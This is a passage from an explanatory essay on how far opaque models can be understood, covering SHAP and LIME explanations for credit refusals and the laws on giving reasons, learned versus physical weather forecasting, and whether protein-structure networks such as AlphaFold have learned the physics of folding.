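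Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in 2024. Their theorems cover methods, including SHAP, in which the inputs' shares add up to the output's difference from a baseline, and each input's share in a sum of two models is the sum of its shares in the two models. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, using an input's share to answer some common questions can be no better than guessing. One such question is whether a small increase in that input would raise the output.

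A made-up example with one input gives the idea. Suppose incomes of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and two models give them these scores:

| | Income 1 | Income 2 | Income 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Model B | 90 | 40 | 20 | 50 |

When a model has only one input, that input's Shapley value is the applicant's score minus the average score. For an applicant with an income of 2, the value is −10 in both models. But earning more would raise the score to 90 in model A and lower it to 20 in model B, so the applicant can't tell from the −10 whether a higher income would help.

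A lender that insists on monotonicity would never use model B, so the theorem has less force in credit, but it still has some. If one model gives scores of 10, 40 and 100 and another gives 40, 40 and 70, both are monotonic, and both again assign the applicant's income a value of −10. If the lender approves scores above 80, a raise would get this applicant the loan under the first model but not under the second.

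The theorems say what can go wrong with some model in the class, so it takes experiments to see how explanations fare with models that people actually train. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested LIME and SHAP on models of Californian house prices and of the quality of red wines. They trained 85 models on each data set and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. Then they shifted one input at a time by a fixed amount and checked whether the prediction moved as the explanation implied:

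| Result | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked input failed to move the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Effects of the top two inputs were out of proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| Correlation between the ranking of inputs and their actual effects | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Random explanations would have a correlation of about zero, so both methods did better than chance. But the first row is a very easy test, and on the wine data the explanations failed it in at least a fifth of cases. The researchers suggest that this is because the eleven chemical measurements are correlated. Credit records have the same problem. For example, the age of a person's oldest account tends to rise with the average age of their accounts.

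On average, shifting 26% to 33% of the inputs that an explanation rated as nearly irrelevant still noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation.

Spieker and colleagues note that failing one of these tests doesn't necessarily mean the method is broken. A Shapley value measures how an applicant differs from the average, not what would happen if the applicant's details changed slightly, so a correct value can still fail. But I expect few refused applicants to see the difference, because "your income was too low" sounds like a statement about what would happen if their income were higher.

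### The case for using them anyway

These methods are more useful to developers than to applicants. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Fewer students trusted the classifier after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. A developer can test such an explanation by removing the snow or retraining the model, so a misleading one wastes some time, but a refused applicant has only the letter to go on.

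Defenders also argue that people should validate explanations for a stated purpose instead of asking whether they are reliable in general. If the purpose is to tell applicants what they could change, the lender can test a suggested change by making it in the applicant's data and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly point out that once the question is precisely defined, running the model many times can answer it better than a complicated attribution method.

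A counterfactual explanation, which tells a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval, is a good answer to much of the criticism of after-the-fact explanations. "With debts of 35% of your income instead of 45%, the model would have approved you" states a fact about the model that anyone with access to it can check. But it isn't a full account of why the model refused, and the lender may have picked it from dozens of equally true statements of the same kind. It also doesn't show that paying off debt would make the applicant more likely to repay, because it describes how the model treats debt, not how debt affects repayment.

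### What lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty applies even when an algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons accurately. It added in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that lenders can't just tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the real one.

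The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. But the circulars were only policy statements. The duty to give reasons for refusals comes from the act and the regulation, which the withdrawal did not change. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three major changes, all of which concern discrimination and not the reasons for refusals.

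American law doesn't require a transparent model. In 2020 the CFPB wrote that the rules had "built-in flexibility that can be compatible with AI algorithms", as quoted in RegReport's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020). But a lender may have trouble meeting a duty to state its real reasons if it can't tell which of two SHAP definitions gives them.

European law developed through a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting her credit was very good and withheld the rest, claiming trade secrecy. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she should get the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores it produced over the surrounding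 year, so that she could check the company's answer.

The court in Vienna referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judges held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision, even when the process is complex. But they didn't adopt the expert's list, holding that a complex formula, or a description of every step, is not concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. They suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which a company can find out by rerunning its model with different data.

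This right covers decisions made without human involvement, but it can also apply to companies that only supply scores. The same court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a decision isn't fully automated. If a lender bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

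It is unclear whether a refused applicant can already rely on Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and amendments published nine days earlier left it unchanged. But those amendments postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for credit scoring as 2 December 2027.

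None of these laws requires a transparent model, and the Luxembourg ruling implies that publishing a complicated one wouldn't be enough. A short rule list like IBM's would make compliance easier, because the rules used to make a decision would also be a concise explanation of it. But lenders have commercial reasons not to use one. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), who first described the entry from Rudin's team in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, doubted that FICO would want to release a readable model even if one existed. They thought they might have served the needs of FICO's customers better than FICO's own.

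The European ruling limits secrecy by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to show the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An official with access to the model could change the applicant's data, rerun the model and find out whether the stated reason is true, even if nobody can follow the model's workings.

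## Weather forecasts: physical equations and learned predictors

Unlike IBM's credit model, which consisted of two short rules, the physical models behind weather forecasts are too large for anyone to take in at once. But each part of them represents something real, such as air pressure or the heat a cloud releases. In the 2020s, neural networks with none of this physics built in overtook them on most measures of accuracy. Some forecasting centres now run both kinds, so weather forecasting is a good test of whether a model of how a system works stays useful when conditions change.

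### How each kind of forecast works

A physical forecast begins with the *analysis*, an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes one, by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with an earlier short-range forecast. ECMWF's physical model, the IFS (Integrated Forecasting System), divides the air into layers of cells, which GeoGarage (2025) describes as 9 km apart. It then applies the laws of motion, heat and moisture to each cell. For the wind, the law is Newton's second law:

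$$\frac{D\mathbf u}{Dt}=-\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p-2\boldsymbol\Omega\times\mathbf u+\mathbf g+\mathbf F$$

The left side is the acceleration of the air. The terms on the right are the push from pressure differences (divided by the air's density $\rho$), the effect of the Earth's rotation, gravity, and friction. The computer works out the acceleration from the current pressures, uses it to calculate the winds a few minutes later, updates the pressures and repeats. A storm cloud may be smaller than one grid cell, so the model can't calculate the motion inside the cloud. Instead, an approximate formula called a parametrisation estimates the cloud's overall effect from the cell's average temperature and moisture.

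By Lipton's definitions, this model is decomposable but not simulatable. A meteorologist can say what every term in its equations is for, but nobody can follow a whole run because it involves millions of cells and thousands of steps.

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Google's learned models, WeatherNext Cyclones. It represents the atmosphere by 84 numbers at each of about a million points on the globe. The network takes in two states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. It then uses its output as input for the next step, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast.

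During training, the developers adjust the network until its outputs match what the weather did over several decades. Nobody has measured the whole atmosphere, so they use a reconstruction, most often ERA5, which ECMWF produced by running a physical model over past decades and correcting it with observations from the time. Learned models therefore get their training examples, and usually their starting states, from physical models.

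Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasters usually run an *ensemble*, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts that differ slightly. If 15 of the 50 have rain in London on Friday, the chance of rain is about 30%.

### Accuracy and cost in 2026

GraphCast and GenCast, the Google DeepMind models that made learned forecasting famous, are no longer current. ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and other experimental models in May 2026. It uses its own learned system, AIFS (Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System), which entered regular service in 2025. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF introduced version 2 of AIFS and a major upgrade of its physical model.

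ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* reports that the first AIFS ensemble improved on the physical ensemble by up to 25%, but was worse higher in the atmosphere, such as for temperature at around 16 km. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that version 2 predicts wave heights with about 10% less error than the upgraded physical model.

Learned models have also improved forecasts of tropical cyclones. In 2023 and 2024, five-day forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones misplaced storms by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physical ensemble. The physical ensemble's average error reached 230 km at about 3.75 days, so the learned model gave about 30 hours' more warning at the same accuracy. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using the learned model's guidance in their official forecasts during the 2025 season.

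Learned forecasts also need much less computing, running in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physical forecast needs a supercomputer. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, put the gain in speed at 10,000 to 100,000 times. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported a smaller saving when it put a learned global model into service in December 2025, saying that a 16-day forecast used 0.3% of the computing of its physical counterpart. None of these figures includes the computing needed to produce the analysis or the training data, both of which still require a physical model.

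Learned predictors need less computation, so forecasters can run larger ensembles. With 50 forecasts, the smallest nonzero risk an ensemble can show is 2%. Alet and colleagues found that, for someone who would act on a risk of one in a thousand, 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were more useful than 50 made five days ahead.

### The gears-level argument

John Wentworth argues in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019) that such savings can be deceptive. A *gears-level* model describes a system's internal parts, so inspecting those parts could prove the model wrong. A black-box model only links inputs to outputs.

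One of his examples is a maze. A person can solve it by trying paths and backing out of dead ends, which requires no understanding, or they can look for a long chain of walls with a single gap in it. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, but the person then knows that every route from one side of the chain to the other must go through that gap, wherever the route starts and finishes. Finding it is worthwhile only for someone who has to solve the maze repeatedly.

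The argument can be written as a comparison of costs:

$$G+nc<nB$$

Here $G$ is the effort of building the gears-level model, $c$ the effort of applying it to a new situation, $B$ the effort of fitting a black box to that situation, and $n$ the number of situations. If $G$ is 100, $c$ is 1 and $B$ is 5, the gears-level model takes less total effort once there are more than 25 situations. Wentworth expects black boxes to lose value as conditions change, and lists neural networks among the methods that often fail to generalise. He also thinks gears-level models lead people to possibilities that nobody would have thought to test.

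He doesn't dismiss black boxes. South American cooks prepared manioc in an elaborate way that removed its cyanide, though they could not have explained the chemistry. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the seemingly pointless steps, and people there fell ill.

Some readers replied that black-box methods can be general and reusable too. People may learn little about medicine from a neural network, but the same training method also works on photographs and speech. Wentworth answered that only the method carries over, and that each new system needs a model fitted from scratch.

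### When the starting data changed

ECMWF soon ran into the problem that Wentworth describes. After AIFS went into service, its forecasts began to show blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) called this "rain pox" and traced it partly to a new version of the physical model, which had changed the soil moisture in the starting data. The May 2026 upgrade would have caused more trouble. When Clare and colleagues started the old AIFS from the new analysis, its errors in air temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. The errors rose because ECMWF had changed how it estimated the state of the atmosphere, not because the climate had shifted.

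*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that used only five months of trial data from the upgraded physical model, mixed with older data. Training on the new data alone in a final step worked less well, because the network either fitted them too closely or failed to learn the new patterns. Some problems remained, especially in the Arctic, where the physical model had a new treatment of snow on sea ice. Measured against each version's own analysis, temperature errors there were up to 30% larger than the old version's had been with the old data. Measured against observations, the new AIFS ensemble still generally outperformed the physical model in the Arctic.

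So the black box did need refitting, as Wentworth predicted, but $B$ was small because the developers could adjust the existing network instead of starting again. Keeping $B$ small depended on having a physical model to supply the new data. ECMWF is also testing a system that could remove this dependence by forecasting directly from observations, without an analysis.

### Record-breaking weather

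Weather more extreme than any in the training data is a more serious challenge for learned models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) compared GraphCast and two other learned models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. A reading counted as a record if it was more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. Over land in 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with one weather event often counting at many neighbouring points.

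Most of the learned models were more accurate than HRES across all days, but HRES was more accurate on the records at nearly every forecast length, and the results for 2018 were similar. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as though the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks could not extrapolate as physical laws can.

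Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, object that the comparison was unfair because its learned models were trained to minimise squared error. The best forecast by that measure is the average of all the outcomes that remain possible, whereas HRES produces one possible outcome.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose temperatures at some place typically vary by 4°C around normal, and a physical forecast equals the true temperature plus a random error of typically 2°C. To minimise squared error, a forecaster should shrink each forecast towards normal, keeping a fraction

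$$k=\frac{4^2}{4^2+2^2}=0.8$$

of its distance from normal. These are the typical errors of the two forecasts:

| Days | Physical forecast | Same forecast, shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 2.0°C | 1.8°C |
| Days 12°C above normal | 2.0°C | 2.9°C |

The shrunk forecast is better overall but worse on extreme days, though it contains exactly the same information. On extreme days it is 2.4°C too low on average, and this error grows in proportion to how far the day is from normal. A growing error like the one Zhang and colleagues found therefore does not by itself show that a network cannot extrapolate.

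But shrinkage is probably only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold at which they counted a forecast as predicting a record, which should largely cancel the effect of shrinkage. HRES still distinguished records from other weather better than GraphCast did.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast), against ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included a corrected version of the physical ensemble, in which a simple equation adjusts the average and spread for each place and forecast length. The equation was fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if the record occurred and 0 otherwise.

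| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Reduction in Brier score, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 39–45% | – |
| Physical, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The raw physical ensemble entirely missed about two in five records. A readable equation fixed most of those misses but made the ensemble predict too many records. The learned ensembles had better Brier scores and predicted about the right number of records.

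The result depends partly on the data used to score the forecasts. ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The table uses the operational analysis, on which developers had fine-tuned both learned models. When the researchers used ERA5 instead, the physical ensemble did better on some measures. When they used observations from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles did better again, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% lower at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours.

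One year of temperatures doesn't show how learned models handle extreme rain or wind. Zhang and colleagues had expected ensembles trained on the same history to have similar trouble with records, but for heat these ensembles have been no worse than the physical ensemble. This may be partly because the records are local. A temperature that breaks the April record in Hamburg is ordinary in Seville, and a network trained on the whole globe has many such days from elsewhere in its training data. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now running its own tests of learned ensembles.

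### Storms missing from the training data

Sun and colleagues tested this kind of transfer directly by training versions of FourCastNet, an early learned model, on different parts of ERA5 from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. For another, they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which excluded roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. Because this removed a quarter of the data, they also trained a control version with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. For two more versions, they removed the strong storms of only one ocean, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

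The researchers tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. The full version and the control predicted the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they underestimated it somewhat. The version trained without strong storms barely predicted pressures below 980 hPa. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than any it had trained on, it predicted that the storm would weaken. All of this version's forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, stayed at the level of a moderate Category 3 storm. It scored as well as the full version on ordinary global weather and predicted the storms' paths about equally well, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

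The versions trained without one ocean's strong storms did much better in that ocean. They predicted that every test storm would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, the version trained without that ocean's strong storms matched the full version on 3 of 13 storms. The network could therefore apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another. But it did not learn about them from the deep low-pressure systems of higher latitudes, which were in every version's training data and get their energy differently.

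The experiment supports Wentworth's claim about storms stronger than any on record, though only for one early network. It also partly supports the reply to him, because a single fitted network did work in a new place, as long as the same process operated there. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case, the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, perhaps because it had been trained on similar events in other regions.

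When examples of strong storms exist, training on better records of them can greatly improve forecasts. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for a cyclone's position than the physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. ERA5 itself understates those winds. The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones added expert records of nearly 5,000 storms to its training data. Its forecasts of maximum wind three days ahead were then 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American physical model with a much finer grid.

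### Do learned models respond as physics requires?

A forecast can be accurate without being physically consistent. In a tropical cyclone, away from the friction of the surface, the inward push of pressure nearly balances the outward effects of rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

Here $V$ is the wind speed at distance $r$ from the centre, $Z$ is the height at which the air has a chosen pressure, $g$ is gravity and $f$ measures the Earth's rotation at that latitude. If the wind is 60 metres per second at 50 km from the centre, $Z$ must rise there by nearly 8 metres per kilometre outwards. Sun and colleagues found that Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfy the equation, but FourCastNet's forecasts don't within about 200 km of the centre. Forecasts from the version trained on all the data didn't satisfy it either, so this failure alone can't explain why only the other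 version failed to predict strong storms.

Newer models may be more consistent. Chalumeau and colleagues tested whether WeatherNext 2 links stronger winds to lower pressures as ECMWF's analysis does. It did, once they allowed for its storms being too weak overall, even though its training had scored each variable separately. This test is less demanding than the balance equation.

Other researchers have tested learned models by disturbing the starting state. In 2024 Hakim and Masanam added local disturbances, such as a patch of steady heating in the tropics, to the learned model Pangu-Weather. The disturbances were unlike any pattern in its training data, but the model responded much as theory predicts the atmosphere would. But Selz and Craig found in 2023 that very small disturbances grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather. The real atmosphere amplifies them quickly, which is known as the butterfly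 effect. Someone relying on the model would therefore overestimate how far ahead the weather could be predicted with near-perfect observations.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model's sensitivity to small disturbances to create an extreme storm. They calculated how each input affects the outcome and used this to search for small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The changes produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners could use such a simulated storm, but how much they should trust it depends on whether the model's physics holds outside the historical record.

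Unphysical behaviour may not show up in accuracy scores. In the previous version of AIFS, air in the tropical circulation rose and sank too fast near the top of the atmosphere. Version 2 corrected this, but Clare and colleagues say the correction did not directly improve its scores. They found the fault by examining the air's motion, which they could do because the network outputs physical quantities, even though its internal calculations are opaque.

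### Hybrids and climate projection

Forecasters can average the predictions of physical and learned models. When Alet and colleagues added WeatherNext Cyclones to the average of models that the National Hurricane Center uses for storm tracks, the error fell by 28%. For maximum winds, the error fell by 6%, and at longer range the existing average beat the learned model on its own. Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes, and the physical models' errors were often more similar to one another than to the learned model's.

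NeuralGCM, which a team led by Google researchers published in 2024, combines physical equations and a learned predictor in one model. It solves the equations for large-scale winds, temperature and pressure on a coarse grid. For each column of air, a neural network then estimates the effects of clouds and other processes that a parametrisation would normally supply. The developers trained the network inside the running model, so it learned corrections that work with the equations over many time steps. The large-scale part of the model is therefore readable, while the opaque network handles processes that physical modellers also have to approximate.

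Given observed sea temperatures, NeuralGCM reproduced several decades of climate reasonably well with a small fraction of the usual computation. But its developers reported that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The right equations for large-scale motion were not enough, because the learned part was trained only on clouds from the recent past.

Climate projection is difficult for learned models partly because it requires so many steps. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, while a century takes about 146,000. An error that warmed the air by 0.001°C per step would add a negligible 0.04°C in ten days, but it would ruin a projection for 2100 unless something in the model counteracted it. The effect being studied is also small. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the Earth's energy balance by about 4 watts per square metre, less than 2% of the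 sunlight the Earth absorbs.

Good short-term forecasts in a warmer world would not solve this. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and others which found that learned models keep fairly robust short-term skill under climate change. In such a test, the starting state already contains the warming that a climate projection would have to predict.

Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger for climate than for daily weather. ECMWF could refit AIFS because it had five months of data from the new system, but a climate model can't be refitted to the climate of 2090 before anyone has observed it. Physical models have a related weakness. Modellers tune the formulas for clouds to the present climate, and the models disagree about future warming largely because of clouds. Developers can train a network on physical simulations of a warmer world rather than observations. The network produces projections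 much faster, but it also learns the simulations' mistakes about clouds.

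## Protein structures: prediction without a theory of folding

Weather forecasters had good physical models long before they had good neural networks, but biologists had no comparable models for predicting the shapes of proteins. They know the forces between atoms, and in principle a computer could use them to simulate a protein folding, but this takes so much computing that researchers have managed it mainly for small proteins. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the finished shape without simulating the folding.

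A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. One question is what that shape is, and another is how the protein reaches it and why it settles there. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, point out that people often say "protein folding" when they mean only the first question. In 2020 the organisers of CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published, announced that DeepMind had "solved" the protein-folding problem with AlphaFold 2 (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). AlphaFold 2 had answered the first question for many proteins, but the second is still open, and a review, *Navigating the landscape of protein folding and proteostasis* (2025), lists predicting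 folding pathways among the tasks for future models.

### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2 works roughly like this:

1. A program searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences.
2. The network uses positions that have changed together over the course of evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a matching mutation in the other. A larger amino acid at one position, for example, may leave room only for a smaller one at its neighbour.
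3. The network keeps one table of numbers about the sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions. It has 48 successive blocks, and each block updates both tables.
4. A final part of the network turns the tables into coordinates. The network then runs again with its own prediction as an extra input, typically about three times.

The network can also take in the known structures of up to four related proteins. Its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), they trained it to produce the structure most likely to appear in that archive. The archive holds finished structures, so the training data contained no examples of proteins partway through folding.

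CASP scores predictions from 0 to 100 by how closely they match the measured shape. On proteins without a useful known relative, the average was 52.9 in 2016 and 65.7 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1 in 2020. Its public database now covers more than 200 million proteins, as King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. The predictions are good enough for practical work. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) cites tests in which chemists found about as many new molecules that bind to a protein, of similar quality, with AlphaFold 2's structures as with measured ones.

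### Does AlphaFold contain an energy function?

Physical chemists do have a general principle for the second question. A protein normally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy $E$, which depends on its sequence $s$ and its shape $x$:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x E(s,x)$$

A program with a good approximation of $E$ could therefore predict the shape from the sequence alone, if it could search through the possible shapes. But if each of 100 links in a chain could take just three positions, the chain would have $3^{100}$ possible shapes, or about $5\times10^{47}$. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed that AlphaFold 2 had learned such an approximation and needed the related sequences mainly to find the right region to search.

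They tested this on 133 proteins with known structures and thousands of candidate shapes for each, of varying accuracy. They gave AlphaFold a sequence and one candidate, entered as if it were the structure of a relative, but no related sequences. Then they scored the candidate by multiplying AlphaFold's two confidence measures by the similarity between the candidate and AlphaFold's output. On average, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' true accuracy, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function, and 0.831 for a neural network built to rank candidates. AlphaFold was much better at telling good shapes from bad ones than at finding good ones. When it had only the sequence, its predictions were poor, with an average similarity to the true shape of 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

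Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely to mean any function that is best near the true shape and generally better for more probable shapes. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025), which used AlphaFold to predict which proteins bind to the protein LC8, concludes that AlphaFold's learned energy function probably resembles the natural one only near the minima.

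This restriction is serious for folding. Suppose a protein can fold by two routes, and the energy barrier on the first is lower by three units of thermal energy. About $e^3\approx20$ molecules then take the first route for every one that takes the second. A function that is accurate only near the finished shape could rank the two barriers in the wrong order and still pick the right structure every time.

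### Predicted and observed folding

Many prediction programs produce a series of intermediate shapes before their final answer. Outeiral and colleagues tested whether these series resemble the way proteins fold by comparing them with experiments on 170 proteins, some of which fold in one step while others pause at an intermediate shape. RoseTTAFold, the best of seven programs at telling the two kinds apart, had an AUC of 0.675, lower than the 0.739 achieved using chain length alone.

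DeepMind supplied the team with one series of predicted shapes per protein from AlphaFold 2. Using these series classified about 61% of proteins correctly, compared with about 66% using chain length (both averaged over the two kinds). For a handful of proteins, experiments had also shown which parts have formed by the intermediate stage. Of the five programs compared with these experiments, only EVfold did better than a coin toss, and AlphaFold 2's intermediates matched poorly for seven of nine proteins. Many of the intermediate shapes, including 30–40% of those from the better programs, had too many overlapping atoms to be physically realistic.

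These results show that people can't read a program's steps as folding, but not that the network has learned nothing about folding, since its developers never asked it to reproduce the process. Two later experiments got more information about folding from AlphaFold 2 by running it in unusual ways. Chang and Perez ran it without related sequences or known structures, and Mehta (2026) reports in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* that the intermediates agreed with experiments. Mehta damaged the network by shrinking and slightly blurring the weights in more and more of its blocks. As the damage spread, the predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small protein, lost its internal contacts in the same order as real ubiquitin does when chemicals unfold it. Random changes of the same size produced only broken chains.

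The match is striking, but ubiquitin is one of the most thoroughly studied proteins. Mehta also tried KaiB, which switches between two shapes. AlphaFold 2 normally predicts only one of them, and none of the damage made it predict the other. Mehta does not claim that the shapes appear in the order a real protein would pass through them.

### When the binding site changes

AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict a protein's shape together with a small molecule bound to it, such as a drug. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position in about 81% of cases, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. When the user specified the binding site, AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 93% of cases, compared with about 60% for a conventional program that calculates physical interactions. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding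 learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether these models had learned why molecules bind. They altered binding sites so that the molecule should no longer fit, and checked whether the models then predicted a different position for it.

Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all 11 amino acids in contact with ATP in three ways and ran four models on each version. With glycine, the smallest amino acid, at every position, all four models still placed ATP in the same position. With bulky phenylalanine, which should fill the binding pocket, the predictions changed more, but ATP stayed in or near the pocket, sometimes overlapping with the protein. The same happened when they replaced each amino acid with one of opposite size and polarity.

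The glycine result is less damning than it looks. When Masters and colleagues simulated the physics, the probability that ATP was bound was 61% for the normal enzyme and still 42% for the glycine version. For the other two versions it was zero, so there the models were clearly wrong, at least if the simulations are right. (Nobody made the altered enzymes in a laboratory.)

The researchers then made the same three changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Before the changes, 78% of its confident predictions had put the molecule in the right place. After the changes, it still put the molecule there 42–52% of the time. The predictions often changed, but far less often than they should have. One likely reason is that a search for related sequences returns much the same proteins when only a few amino acids have changed, so most of the network's input stays the same.

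Memorization of CDK2 can't fully explain the mistake, because three of the four models also made it with MEK1, an enzyme bound to a drug-like molecule that was in none of their training data. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) reports that the accuracy of current models depends strongly on similarity to the training data, whichever measure of success is used. The weather network that had never trained on strong storms had a similar problem.

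### Looking inside the networks

Folding networks do use some chemistry. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, studied three of them: ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. They wanted to find out where in the calculation a stretch of chain becomes a helix (a coil) or a hairpin (two strands side by side). They ran a network on a protein with a hairpin and copied some of its internal numbers into a run on a protein with a helix, then checked whether the helix turned into a hairpin. In the early blocks it worked to copy the numbers for single amino acids, and in later blocks the numbers for pairs. (In Boltz-1 the first stage is very short.)

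The team also found a pattern in the numbers from early in the calculation that separates positively from negatively charged amino acids, and they changed it without changing the sequence. Setting the pattern to opposite charges on two neighbouring helices could produce a hairpin. In ESMFold, setting it to the same charge on both strands of an existing hairpin pushed them about 10 ångströms apart. Later in the calculation, the numbers for pairs of amino acids act as a rough map of distances.

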